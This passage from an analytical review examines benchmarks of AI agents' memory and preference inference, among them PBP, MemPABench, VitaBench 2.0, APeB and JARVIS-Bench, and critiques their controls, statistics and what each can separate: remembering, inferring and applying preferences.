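The Finance score is also less impressive than it looks. A question like the one about the lost card requires the model to get two routines right. If it gets each right independently with probability p, it answers p² of such questions correctly. Guessing gives 0.5² = 25%, and a score of 43% corresponds to p ≈ 0.66. So if all the finance questions had this form, Qwen would have chosen the right routine only about two times in three when given the annotated evidence.

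HorizonBench has a cleaner control, and Li and colleagues ran it on newer models. In the benchmark's histories, a life event changes a user's preference without the user saying so. For example, one user likes Socratic discussion but prefers direct advice after becoming a chief executive. For 200 questions, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon only the relevant conversations. The models scored 27% and 58%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. That sentence does not specify which reply to pick, so the gain is much better evidence that the models had failed to infer the change.

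It is less certain whether they should have inferred it. Li and colleagues also followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked how events in their lives affected six related preferences. Only 17.5% of the events shifted two or more of those preferences by at least three points on a seven-point scale. When a user changes jobs, a model that keeps to the preferences they last stated may therefore be right about most people, even if it is wrong about the benchmark's users.

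### Blind human review

The models' low scores would mean little if people could not answer the questions either, so Zhang and colleagues had two reviewers work independently through 1,469 of the 3,328 questions. For each question, the reviewers saw the request, the options and a packet of relevant sessions, including suggestions the user had not accepted. They did not see the gold answer or any model's answer, and they could leave a question blank if no option was clearly right. A third reviewer, who also did not see the gold answer, settled disagreements.

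| Domain | Questions reviewed | First reviewer matched the gold answer | Second reviewer matched it | Left blank (first / second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 200 | 200 of 200 | 199 of 200 | 0 / 0 |
| Finance | 340 | 340 of 340 | 336 of 336 | 0 / 4 |
| Software | 311 | 310 of 311 | 309 of 309 | 0 / 2 |
| Travel | 618 | 515 of 577 | 501 of 564 | 41 / 54 |

In the first three domains, the reviewers were almost always correct, so ambiguous evidence can explain very little of the models' error there. Qwen's 43% in Finance with the annotated evidence looks poor by comparison. The comparison is not exact, because the reviewers also had a list of criteria covering scope, exceptions and unaccepted suggestions, while the model was told only to use information that was supported and currently applicable. The reviewers also did not have to search a history of 540 sessions.

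The four blanks in Finance were justified. Each of those requests specified where part of the output should go, but none of the options did. The researchers corrected all four before the final tests.

Travel was harder for people too. Counting blanks as misses, the reviewers matched the gold answer on 83% and 81% of the questions. The example with the hot tub may show why. It also involves a user who has wanted both a coffee maker and a fridge, and two rooms that each have only one of them. The gold answer treats the rooms as equal options until the user confirms. Many good human assistants would instead put the room with the coffee maker first and keep the other as a backup until the user confirms, but that option is marked wrong.

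Zhang and colleagues revised 79 travel questions, and all 79 passed a second review. Their table of quality judgements gives Travel a perfect score on every criterion, but it shows the results after these revisions. The first-round answers are a better guide to how clear the questions were.

### Invented lives

The reviewers checked whether the sessions support the answers, but not whether real people would behave this way. The finance user sees a list of options in early 2021 and picks "the first" from it in March 2023, more than 230 sessions later. A real customer would have forgotten the order of the list and would probably say what they wanted, which would make the agent's job easier. Real users are harder for an agent to handle in other ways, since they contradict themselves, drop a routine without announcing it and accept a suggestion by saying nothing. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User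 Simulation for Agentic Tasks* scored simulated users from 0 to 100 on how closely they resembled people. The best language model scored 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7.

Real conversations also depend on the past much less often than the questions in HABIT-Bench, which were all designed to depend on the user's history. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains ten people's chats with an AI companion over periods of up to 120 days. Only 3.4% of the people's messages depended on something said earlier, and the earlier message was typically more than 2,000 messages back. That percentage may not carry over to other assistants, because chatting with a companion is different from requesting a task such as freezing a bank card, and two of the ten people wrote most of the messages. Still, HABIT-Bench would not penalise an agent for looking for a habit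 behind every request, which users could find tiresome.

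## Separating inference from use: PBP and the Know and Act tests

Zhang and colleagues' stronger control in HABIT-Bench could not distinguish a failure to infer a habit from a failure to act on it. Preference-based Planning (PBP), which Xu and colleagues built for simulated household robots and published at EMNLP 2026, separates the two. The robots make no tool calls, but their plans consist of similar units, such as `Pick_apple` or `Place_apple_on_table`.

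### Three demonstrations and an incomplete instruction

PBP covers 290 preferences at three levels:

| Level | Preferences | What they settle | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 75 | How to carry out a single action | Fill a cup halfway or to the top |
| Option | 135 | A rule for a kind of object | Keep perishable food in the fridge |
| Sequence | 80 | The order of several tasks | Clean surfaces before putting things on them |

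The main experiments use only the rules and the orderings. In each test, the model receives three demonstrations of past behaviour, with no label for the preference behind them. It then receives a new scene and an instruction that leaves out what the user wants. One of the paper's examples uses the preference "Put fruit on the bed":

| Episode | On the bed | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | Orange, apple | DVD on the table |
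| Demonstration 2 | Banana, orange | Club sandwich on the countertop |
| Demonstration 3 | Strawberry | Pen on the table, textbook in the bookcase |
| Test | ? | The scene contains a grape, a pencil and a banana |

The first demonstration would also fit a rule about food in general, but the sandwich in the second excludes that rule. GPT-4.1 put the grape and the banana on the bed, as the preference requires. Llama 3 8B put the pencil there too, so it had learned to put objects on the bed but not which objects belonged there.

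Few people keep fruit on the bed, so a model is unlikely to guess this rule. It could still get the right answer by copying. The banana appears in the second demonstration, the grape is most like the strawberry, and the pencil is most like the pen. A robot could put each object where it had seen the most similar object go. It would then put the banana and the grape on the bed and the pencil on the table without forming a rule about fruit.

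### Three routes from behaviour to a plan

Xu and colleagues compared three conditions:

1. **Direct planning.** The model receives the demonstrations, the instruction, the scene and a list of possible actions, and writes a plan. The prompt does not mention preferences.
2. **Preference first.** The model names the preference that applies to the new task, choosing from a list of all the possible ones. A second prompt then gives it this preference in place of the demonstrations, and it writes the plan.
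3. **True preference.** The model receives the second prompt with the correct preference filled in.

They scored each plan by its Levenshtein distance from a reference plan. This is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. Suppose the two plans are:

reference: open fridge, pick apple, wash apple, place apple on table

robot: open fridge, pick apple, place apple on counter

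The distance is 2, because the robot's plan needs one insertion (washing the apple) and one substitution (the table for the counter). A perfect plan scores 0. The reference plans averaged 15.8 actions for rules and 35.9 for orderings.

| Model | Rules: direct | Rules: preference first | Rules: true preference | Orderings: direct | Orderings: preference first | Orderings: true preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
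| GPT-5.5 | 6.07 | 2.41 | 0.14 | 21.92 | 12.48 | 9.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.72 | 2.56 | 0.16 | 21.47 | 13.84 | 9.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.72 | 4.28 | 0.16 | 24.51 | 12.57 | 10.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.74 | 9.67 | 8.22 | 31.79 | 25.46 | 19.02 |

Gemini received the demonstrations as video frames, while the other three models received written logs of the same actions. None of the four was among the strongest models available by December 2026.

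When given the true rule, GPT-5.5 planned almost perfectly, so nearly all of its error in direct planning came from not having or not using the preference. This supports Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the models struggle to acquire preferences rather than to plan. But a rule like "put fruit on the bed" nearly spells out the plan, so the near-zero distance is only weak evidence of planning ability.

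The conclusion is weaker for orderings, where GPT-5.5's plans were still almost ten edits away from the reference even when it was given the true preference. Some of those edits may be harmless, because PBP compares each plan with a single reference and there is often more than one good way to cook a meal and tidy up. A single ordering mistake can also count as many edits. For example, a robot that does two eight-action tasks in the wrong order can score 16.

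Two of the figures for rules fit together badly. GPT-5.5 named the right rule in 92.5% of cases. If its plans in those cases were as good as with the true preference, the other 7.5% must have had an average distance of about 30 to produce the overall 2.41:

0.925 × 0.14 + 0.075 × 30 ≈ 2.4

The distance between two sequences can't exceed the length of the longer one, and 30 is almost twice the length of an average reference plan. Either a wrong rule led to very long plans, or the scorers accepted as correct some rules that still misled the planner.

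### Whether the direct planner was copying

GPT-5.5's distance on rules fell by more than half when it had to name the preference first. This could mean that the direct planner had been imitating the demonstrations and that naming a preference led it to infer what the user wanted, but the gain has at least two other possible explanations.

The direct planner may have done worse because nothing in its prompt mentioned the user's preferences. Xu and colleagues tested this by asking the planner to work out the preference silently and write down only the plan. Gemini's distance on rules fell from 8.72 to 4.56, close to the 4.28 it reached when it stated the preference. Llama 3 8B did slightly better on rules when it left the preference unstated. For orderings, silent reasoning gave Gemini about 70% of the gain from stating the preference. Most of the improvement therefore came from telling the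 model to consider preferences. A one-sentence reminder had a similar effect in PrefEval.

The model also had more help when it named the preference first, because that prompt listed every possible preference and the direct prompt did not. Picking "put fruit on the bed" from a list is easier than coming up with it.

Some of the direct planner's mistakes look like the opposite of copying. After demonstrations in which the user washed fruit before cutting it, Gemini often skipped the washing. A robot that copied the demonstrations would have washed the fruit. Researchers could test for copying by checking whether the wrong actions in a plan came from the demonstrations, for instance by changing an irrelevant detail in the demonstrations and seeing whether the plan changed too.

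### Guesses, extra demonstrations and new rooms

Without any demonstrations, GPT-5.5 named 82.0% of the rules correctly from the instruction, the room and the list of possible answers. With demonstrations, it named 92.5%. For orderings, its accuracy was 18.7% without demonstrations and 78.0% with them. The orderings are therefore much better evidence that the model learned something from the user's behaviour, even though its plans for them were worse.

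Xu and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations, using one, two, three or five. More demonstrations generally helped, with diminishing returns, although EILEV, a small video model, sometimes did worse with five than with three. The improvement doesn't separate inference from copying, because an extra demonstration can rule out a mistaken rule, as the club sandwich did, but also gives a copying robot more objects to match.

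Changing the room is a better test. A robot that has learned only to carry an apple from one particular fridge to one particular table can repeat this in the same kitchen. In another home, neither the fridge nor the table is there, so the robot needs a more general description, such as "apples go on a table". The researchers compared tests in the same room and with the same objects as the demonstrations with tests that shared only the preference. These are the percentages of preferences that the models named correctly:

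| Model | Rules: same room | Rules: new scene | Orderings: same room | Orderings: new scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 86.9 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.9 | 63.3 | 68.2 | 52.1 |

On orderings, Gemini lost 16 points and GPT-5.5 lost 9. The video models also tended to succeed on different cases in the two settings, which suggests that they had partly tied the preference to how the room looked. But GPT-5.5 read logs that already named every object and action, so some of Gemini's larger loss may come from trouble recognising things in an unfamiliar kitchen. The comparison also tested only whether models could name preferences, not whether direct plans got worse in a new room, so it can't establish that the direct planner was imitating past actions.

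A demonstration is also much easier to learn from than a long conversational history. Each one lasts one to five minutes and records every action, all generated by a program that followed the chosen preference. The model receives only the three relevant demonstrations, whereas a finance user in HABIT-Bench has 540 sessions, most of them about something else. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot in a real home would first have to find the right memories.

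### Asking what the agent knows, then watching what it does

Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, put memory back into the test. Their study, from July 2026, covers 1,000 preferences, 20 for each of 50 invented people. Each person's history contains about 80 conversations, and exactly one of them reveals any given preference. The researchers prepared three versions of that conversation. For a pollen allergy, they were roughly:

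- **Explicit:** the user says that they get hay fever every spring.
- **Incidental:** the user wants help with an email, which happens to mention frequent sneezing and a meeting at a tea house instead of the park.
- **Inferential:** the user describes sneezing on windy days among the blossoms and asks for tablets that won't make them sleepy, but never mentions an allergy.

Two tests then target the same preference in separate sessions, so that one can't serve as a reminder for the other. In the Know test, the user asks, "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" and GPT-5 judges the reply against the correct answer. In the Act test, the user asks for a location and packing list for a spring picnic without mentioning pollen. The model being tested also answers this request without any history. The agent passes only if the judge finds that its reply takes the allergy into account in a way that the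 reply without history does not.

The main measure is the utilisation rate:

utilisation rate = preferences that pass both tests / preferences that pass the Know test

The researchers tested 16 systems with five kinds of architecture. Four models read the whole history, one system searched it for keywords and three searched it by meaning. Another four stored extracted facts or graphs of connected facts, and the last four let the agent manage its own memory. All twelve systems that did not read the whole history used GPT-4o-mini to write their replies.

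| Model with the whole history | Measure | Explicit | Incidental | Inferential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Know | 99.0% | 37.2% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o | Act | 37.7% | 22.7% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4o | Utilisation | 37.9% | 28.5% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | Know | 99.5% | 56.1% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | Act | 71.9% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | Utilisation | 71.9% | 47.1% | 52.2% |

When the user had stated the preference, GPT-4o could almost always recall it but used it little more than a third of the time. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acted on about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall. Newer models, such as those available by December 2026, may do better.

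When it read the whole history, GPT-4o-mini used only 16.3% of the preferences it could recall. With Mem0, a memory system that extracts short facts from each conversation, the same model used 54.6%. It could evidently act on many more preferences than it did with the full history, and they were easier to pick out from a list of facts than from tens of thousands of tokens of chat.

Not all models share the weakness that Feng and colleagues report, which is that agents were worst at using health preferences. GPT-4o did have it, using 15.5% of the health preferences it recalled compared with 32.1% of all preferences, which would be worrying for a user with an allergy. Claude and Gemini used 71.3% and 61.8% of the health preferences they recalled, both above their own averages.

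### What the paired tests can miss

Without a history, none of the four underlying models passed more than 3% of the Know tests, so guessing without knowledge of the user can't explain the high scores. This control is less informative than it appears, because a model with no history will naturally reply that it doesn't know, while one that has read 80 conversations may be more willing to say yes. A stricter control would keep the history and remove only the conversation about pollen.

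The Know question also names the topic. An agent may have read about the sneezing and the blossom without concluding anything, then worked out the allergy only when the user asked about allergies. If it later recommends a picnic in a meadow, the tests classify it as having known about the allergy and failed to act, when it may never have made the inference on its own.

The Act test has the opposite problem, since agents can pass it without being able to recall the preference. For incidental preferences, GPT-4o's results imply:

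passed both tests: 37.2% × 28.5% ≈ 10.6%

passed only the Act test: 22.7% − 10.6% = 12.1%

share of unrecalled preferences that passed the Act test: 12.1 / (100 − 37.2) ≈ 19%

So GPT-4o passed the Act test for about 19% of the preferences it could not recall and 28.5% of those it could. Recall raised the pass rate by less than ten percentage points. Some of the passes without recall may be luck. In others, a detail such as the tea house may have influenced the reply even though the model never connected it with an allergy.

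To find out why agents failed to act, Feng and colleagues reran the Act test on all 722 cases in which Mem0 had passed the Know test but failed the Act test. They first put the original conversation in the model's input, and then a single sentence stating the preference. They attributed the failure to retrieval if the conversation was enough for the agent to pass, to comprehension if only the sentence was enough, and to application if neither was.

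| Step blamed | Explicit (273 cases) | Incidental (168 cases) | Inferential (281 cases) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 48.7% | 11.3% | 24.9% | 30.7% |
| Comprehension | 34.8% | 69.6% | 60.9% | 53.0% |
| Application | 16.5% | 19.0% | 14.2% | 16.2% |

An agent that passed the Know test can still fail to retrieve the pollen conversation here, because a question about allergies matches that conversation much better than a request for a picnic spot does.

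The label "comprehension" is doubtful for explicit preferences. GPT-4o-mini surely understands a user who says that pollen gives them hay fever, yet in 34.8% of explicit-preference cases the conversation did not help and the bare sentence did. The sentence probably worked as a hint that the preference mattered for the request. If so, many of these failures should count as application failures, and 16.2% understates how often the model was given the preference and didn't use it.

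### Supplying the preference

A more direct way to measure application is to tell the agent what the user wants. Li, Chen and colleagues did this in *Why Bother Me Again?* (October 2026) for interaction preferences, which concern how a user likes to be helped. For example, a user may want short replies or want the agent to ask before it sends anything. Their benchmark, MemPABench, has four simulated users who each work with an agent over 99 sessions.

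At a set point in each test, the agent must declare which setting it has chosen, such as hiding or showing its reasoning. It then writes its reply. A judge who can't see the declared choice rates the reply's fit with the user's preference from 1 to 5, so the choice and the behaviour can be scored separately. The researchers tested four models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, both without memory and with the correct setting and its definition in the prompt.

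Five of the 30 settings were especially hard to carry out. They were hiding the reasoning, replying tersely, offering few alternatives and two ways of asking for missing information. For these five, the results were:

| | No memory | Correct setting supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chose the right setting | 33% | 96% |
| Reply rated 4 or 5 | 24% | 59% |

When the prompt stated the preference, the agent had nothing to remember or infer. It almost always declared the right choice, but its replies often didn't match that choice. In one test, HY4-Preview chose to hide its reasoning and then included a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons. The models tended to say too much and ask too little, which is probably how they behave by default.

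These figures describe the hardest settings, which the researchers chose because of their poor results. In the other 25 settings, 95% of replies were rated 4 or 5 once the agent had chosen correctly. The problem may also be smaller for tool calls, because an agent that chooses Economy only has to write `flight_class=Economy`, whereas an agent that chooses to be terse has to stay terse for a whole reply.

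MemPABench also shows how a preference can get lost between storage and use. One user objected to a reminder that the agent had sent unprompted, and all four memory systems in the study stored the objection. When the agent next had to decide whether to contact the user, three of the four failed to retrieve it. In a wider sample, Li and colleagues found that those three systems supplied a relevant interaction preference in only 7 of 334 cases. The fourth, which keeps its notes in a single file and shows the agent all of it, did so in 60 of 111. It was the only system that clearly improved the agents' choices, which were right 59.2% of the time with it, about 50% with the other three, and 49.6% without memory.

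### Facts that agents hold and do not use

*When Does Memory Help?*, a preprint dated July 2026, measured the same gap for tool calls. In a typical task, a customer agrees on a refund in one session, changes the amount in another, and later asks the agent to pay it. The memory system searched past sessions by meaning. In 55 tests, the material it gave GPT-4.1-mini included the latest value, and the model used that value in 30. It failed to use the correct value in the other 45%, with a margin of error of about 13 points.

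The true rate is probably somewhat lower. A person checked 100 cases by hand and found seven in which the agent had used the values but the tracing software missed it, usually because the agent had changed their format. In those cases, the software never counted values as used when they weren't. The search could also return both the old and new amounts without indicating which was newer. An agent that then paid the old amount had picked the wrong part of its memory rather than ignored it.

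Some agents also hold back for good reasons. In a separate check with complete transcripts, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 75% of such tasks, while the three models in the main experiment completed all of them. Opus often quoted the correct amount and then asked for a supervisor's approval, because the only evidence for the new refund was the customer's request. Many shops would want their staff to do the same. All of these values were stated facts, so the 45% doesn't cover preferences that an agent has to infer, though agents seem unlikely to be more willing to act on their own guesses.

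### Not remembering, not inferring and not applying

An agent that books Business for the thrifty user may have failed to remember the cheap bookings, failed to infer the preference from them, or failed to apply it. Putting the original conversation back in the model's input, as Feng and colleagues did, shows whether the agent failed to remember. Replacing the behaviour with the true preference, as in PBP, shows whether it failed to infer. Supplying the preference and scoring the action separately from the stated choice, as in MemPABench, shows whether it failed to apply the preference.

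None of these studies measures all three failures on tool calls that depend on a preference spread over many sessions. An overall score can't show which failure caused an error. If an agent gets each of the three steps right 80% of the time, independently, it succeeds in 0.8³ ≈ 51% of cases. An agent that always remembers and infers correctly, but applies what it has learned only half the time, succeeds in 50%. A better search function would help an agent that forgets, but not one that can already see every booking and describes the user as thrifty, yet still books business class.

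## Long, noisy histories: VitaBench 2.0, APeB and JARVIS-Bench

Real people place orders for friends, look at things they never buy and forget to write down what they did. Three benchmarks include some of this noise. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) simulates people who use an app to order food, visit shops and book travel. *APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) uses the records of real shoppers. *Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) introduces JARVIS-Bench, which combines volunteers' diaries with invented entries.

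| | VitaBench 2.0 | APeB | JARVIS-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 56 invented people | 5,648 real shoppers | 42 real volunteers |
| History | Chats and app activity, over four years on average | Up to 60 days of app activity | 28 to 44 days of diary entries, about half of them invented |
| Task | Place an order or make a booking | Pick the product the user bought | Predict the user's survey answers |
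| Right answer | A list of criteria | The recorded purchase | The user's own answer |

### VitaBench 2.0: live tasks for invented users

Each user has 10 to 20 tasks in date order, and there are 819 tasks across all users. Before each task, the agent receives new chats and new entries in a log of the user's searches, orders and reviews. It must then complete the order in a simulated app with 66 tools. Each user has about 41 preferences, for a total of more than 2,000. Over a user's history, an average of 36 preferences appear, 8 lapse and 5 change. HABIT-Bench also includes changing habits, but its agents only choose among four written options.

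About 20% of the recorded behaviour is misleading or irrelevant. It includes orders for other people, passing crazes and cancelled purchases.

A language model filled each task with at least 40 products, only one of which is right. Many of the others satisfy the request but conflict with the user's tastes, and the model was prompted to make these more tempting with famous brands and high ratings. The right product never comes from the highest-rated shop. An agent that ignores the user's tastes and picks something popular will therefore usually fail. This is a good precaution against lucky guesses, but the published leaderboard doesn't include a run without the history, so it's unclear how well the precaution works.

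Copying can still solve some of the tasks. In one example, a teacher who drinks her fruit tea with half sugar and no ice tells the agent to choose watermelon flavour from now on, and she orders a watermelon tea the next day. If she later asks for a fruit tea, the agent can simply match that order. But the misleading records defeat the simplest rules, such as copying the latest drink in the log, because that drink might have been for a colleague.

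Other preferences lapse without any trace in the record. A user's pregnancy-related preferences, for example, end some time after the pregnancy does. The old orders are still the latest evidence, so an agent that copies them will be wrong. It can work out that they no longer apply if it understands why the user placed them. This is a much better test of inference than the watermelon tea, but Chen and colleagues do not score the two kinds of case separately.

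GPT-4.1 plays the user and also judges the result. The agent has to meet every criterion. In one task with seven criteria, a user craving something sweet asks for a Cantonese dessert soup at home. Two of the criteria depend entirely on her past: the soup must contain durian, and the shop's rating must be at least 4.3. She had said she loves durian, so the agent can look that up. The rating is harder to justify as something to infer, because her orders alone could hardly show whether her limit was 4.3 or 4.2. Long lists of criteria also lower the scores, since each criterion is another chance to fail.

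### Scores on VitaBench 2.0

Each agent attempts every task four times, which gives three scores. Avg@4 is the average success rate, Pass@4 is the share of tasks with at least one success, and Pass^4 is the share with four successes. Suppose an agent completes one task in all four attempts, another in two and a third in none. Its Avg@4 is 50%, its Pass@4 is 67% and its Pass^4 is 33%.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, got almost exactly these scores. It failed about a third of the tasks on every attempt, so most of its errors were not random slips. Part of this consistency arises because the researchers set the temperature (the randomness in a model's choice of words) to zero, which makes repeated runs more alike.

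They also tested two memory designs, neither of which lets the agent see the full history. In the first, the model keeps a summary of the user's preferences, limited to about 4,000 tokens, and rewrites it whenever new records arrive. In the second, a search system returns up to eight passages from the records that resemble the request. The models in this table all reasoned before answering:

| Model | Full history: Avg@4 | Full history: Pass@4 | Full history: Pass^4 | Summary: Avg@4 | Search: Avg@4 |
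|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.3% | 66.4% | 33.7% | 45.4% | 43.0% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro | 47.4% | 68.3% | 27.0% | 42.8% | 33.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.2% | 64.9% | 29.5% | 44.9% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5 | 44.1% | 65.8% | 22.6% | 42.1% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.1% | 60.5% | 10.9% | 37.8% | 32.0% |
| o4-mini | 21.0% | 43.3% | 4.7% | 27.0% | 26.1% |

None of these models was among the strongest available by December 2026. Most did worse with the search system than with the full history, but about half did better with the summary. Chen and colleagues conclude more broadly that most models did worse with memory. With the summary, the strongest models lost a few points and many weaker ones gained, probably because the weaker ones had more trouble with long inputs.

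The summary is closer to preference abstraction than the search is, and it had the higher average for all six models in the table. But the gap is often small, and for Claude Opus 4.6 the search was more reliable, with a Pass^4 of 29.9% compared with 25.9% for the summary. A summary can also just list past choices, so its higher average is weak evidence that abstraction helped.

To find out why agents failed, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 read the full records of two DeepSeek models and sort their errors. Most errors concerned preferences rather than tools. The agents often chose highly rated or popular products over ones that suited the user. These results partly reflect the design of the tasks, because the tempting products encourage this mistake and the researchers deliberately kept the tools simple.

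An oracle control suggests that inferring users' preferences may not have been the agents' main difficulty. When the researchers supplied the true preferences, the average for the Claude models rose only from 46.0% to 51.2%, and the average for the DeepSeek models rose from 44.1% to 52.7%. The agents still failed about half of the tasks, so some failures must have come from applying the preferences or from the rest of the task.

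Agents did especially badly when they had to ask a question first. In one example, a user drinks strong coffee in the morning but can only handle weak coffee in the afternoon. The user asks for a coffee before a meeting without saying when the meeting is. An agent that repeats the last order has at best an even chance of getting it right, and even an agent that knows the rule has to ask for the time. On tasks like this, the Claude models averaged 27.4%.

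### APeB: choosing among products the user considered

Yang and colleagues took their cases from a video app with a built-in shop. They selected sessions in which a user searched at least twice, viewed at least ten products or videos and bought something within 30 minutes of the first search. The user also had to view at least nine other products in the same category as the purchase. Every product the user viewed became a candidate, about 14 per session on average, and the agent has to pick the one the user bought.

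GPT-5.2 ranked the purchased product first 25.6% of the time against these hard candidates, which the user had viewed, and 95.9% of the time against randomly chosen products. Random alternatives mostly test whether a model can distinguish between types of product, such as shampoo and shoes.

Each case has two versions of the request. The early query is the user's first relevant search, such as "campus ootd" (outfit of the day), and the final query is the last specific one, such as "oversized long-sleeve". The history contains 187 interactions on average, including 18 orders. The agent usually sees 60 of these interactions, chosen mainly from the relevant category. The table shows how often each system ranked the purchased item first. A random guess would be right about 7% of the time.

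| System | Early query | Final query |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no history | 23.8% | 33.4% |
| GPT-5.2, 60 records | 25.6% | 37.4% |
| GPT-5.2, 60 records and search tools | 26.2% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.5, 60 records and search tools | 26.6% | 43.2% |
| UniSAR, no history | 14.1% | 18.3% |
| UniSAR, with history | 25.9% | 29.2% |

UniSAR is a recommendation model trained on past searches and purchases. The user's history nearly doubled its score on early queries but added less than two points to GPT-5.2's. So most of GPT-5.2's right answers on these queries needed no knowledge of the user. A better-worded request helped GPT-5.2 far more than the history did.

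### Shuffled, longer and condensed histories

Three controls changed only the history, each on 500 sessions with early queries:

| Change to the history | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | DeepSeek-R1 | 24.2% | 21.9% |
| Shuffled | Qwen3-235B | 22.7% | 20.5% |
| 240 records instead of 60 | DeepSeek-R1 | 24.2% | 23.8% |
| 240 records instead of 60 | Qwen3-235B | 22.7% | 21.9% |
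| Extracted preferences instead of raw records | GPT-4.1-mini | 23.2% | 24.4% |
| Extracted preferences instead of raw records | Qwen3-235B | 22.9% | 24.8% |
| Extracted preferences instead of raw records | GPT-5.2 | 25.4% | 25.3% |

Shuffling seems to mean giving users each other's histories, since Yang and colleagues contrast it with histories that match the user. Shuffling lowered both scores by about two points, roughly what the history had added. Longer histories did not help, so the useful records were probably among the first 60 or too hard to pick out from the rest.

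For the last control, GPT-5.2 listed the user's preferences from the query and raw history, without seeing the candidates. The model under test then received this list instead of the records. GPT-4.1-mini gained 1.2 points, or about six sessions in 500, and GPT-5.2 gained nothing. Scores should have risen sharply if the agents mainly lacked a clear description of the user.

This is evidence against that explanation, but it is weaker than it looks because both conditions included an abstraction step. The standard prompt already told every model to list the user's relevant preferences before ranking the products. For GPT-5.2, the control only moved that step into a separate request to the same model. The other two models received a description from a stronger model, which may be why they improved.

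A general preference may also do little to separate the candidates. In PBP, the household robot test, a preference such as "put fruit on the bed" nearly settles the plan. But a shopper who likes cheap, gentle moisturisers has probably just viewed a dozen of them, so an agent could describe this shopper perfectly and still have no good reason to choose one over another.

The histories contain information that the main test hardly reveals. In a separate test, models compared the product the user bought with one alternative at a time. GPT-5.2 chose correctly 70.8% of the time from the query alone, 68.1% with another user's history and 83.1% with the correct user's history. The main prompt listed only titles and prices, while the paired test probably included details such as ingredients and sizes. When GPT-5.2 was given only each product's price, promotion and delivery terms, its accuracy on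 such pairs fell to 58.2%. Some of the low scores in the main test may therefore come from missing product details rather than poor use of the history.

None of these controls separates inference from copying. If a user bought the same face cream a month earlier, an agent can find it in the history and pick it again. Substituting another user's history would remove both that purchase and the evidence of the user's broader tastes, so agents that copy and agents that infer would both do worse. Yang and colleagues report no check for repeat purchases, which could be common because personal care, food and drink make up 43% of the cases. Their planned public release replaces each brand name with a consistent substitute, so an agent could still match brands.

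Deleting every past record of the purchased product, and then every record of its brand, would test for copying. If accuracy stayed the same, the agent would probably be relying on something more general than those records.

### JARVIS-Bench: five levels of information

For JARVIS-Bench, 70 people recorded their meals, work, shopping, travel and leisure on their phones. They also answered 100 four-option multiple-choice questions about their preferences. These answers are the gold answers, so no researcher had to decide what the behaviour meant. Zhang and colleagues dropped people who logged too little, left the survey incomplete or did not confirm that their expanded record was plausible, which left 42 participants and 4,200 answers.

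The diaries had many gaps, so a language model wrote extra events, which make up about half of each record. The model worked from a summary of the person's survey answers. It was told to show preferences only through behaviour, such as a late dinner, and never to repeat a question or an option.

The researchers then tested 54 models at five levels of information:

| What the model receives | Average of 54 models | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
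|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 34.8% | 35.4% | 35.0% |
| First 14 days | 45.4% | 50.0% | 51.2% |
| Whole record | 47.2% | 54.0% | 55.0% |
| Whole record and a profile | 50.7% | 57.2% | 58.9% |
| All of this and the survey digest | 61.7% | 70.0% | 73.2% |

GPT-6 Astra scored highest both with the whole record and with the digest. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were close to the strongest public models in December 2026, so these results are more current than those from the other two benchmarks.

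Random guessing is right 25% of the time, so models gain about ten points just from knowing what people tend to prefer. Most of the further gain comes from the first two weeks of the record. GPT-5 did slightly worse with the whole record than with 14 days (43.4% against 44.7%), while GPT-6 Astra gained almost four points from the extra days.

The final level is a loose oracle control. The digest is deliberately vague, so a model still has to work out which answer it implies. But because the digest comes from the survey itself, the 73.2% is a poor measure of how well GPT-6 Astra can understand a person from their behaviour. The 55.0% is a better measure, though the invented events make it harder to interpret too.

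Zhang and colleagues removed those events and tested four models again:

| Model | No history | Real entries only | Real and invented entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 34.7% | 38.1% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 36.0% | 38.6% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.8% | 38.7% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.2% | 30.8% | 32.8% |

They conclude that the invented events make the evidence denser rather than creating it. But the real diary raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 3.4 points and the invented events added another 11, which suggests the opposite. A language model that had read about the person's answers wrote those events, so Gemini may largely have been recovering hints that the other model had written into them.

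Removing half of any record would lower scores somewhat, so a fairer comparison would replace the invented events with ones written without the digest. The researchers repeated the process for 15 people with a different language model as the writer, and five tested models kept the same ranking. But the new writer model also received a digest of the answers, so this check does not address the problem.

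The survey format does not rule out copying either. An agent asked about bedtime, for instance, could choose the most common time in the diary.

### Whether evidence transfers between areas of life

The cross-domain test seems closest to the thrifty user, whose restaurants and rental cars reveal a preference about flights. In one version, Zhang and colleagues removed all events from one area of life and asked about that same area. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the whole record:

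| Area removed | GPT-5, average of three sizes | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leisure | −12.8 | −15.5 | −10.5 |
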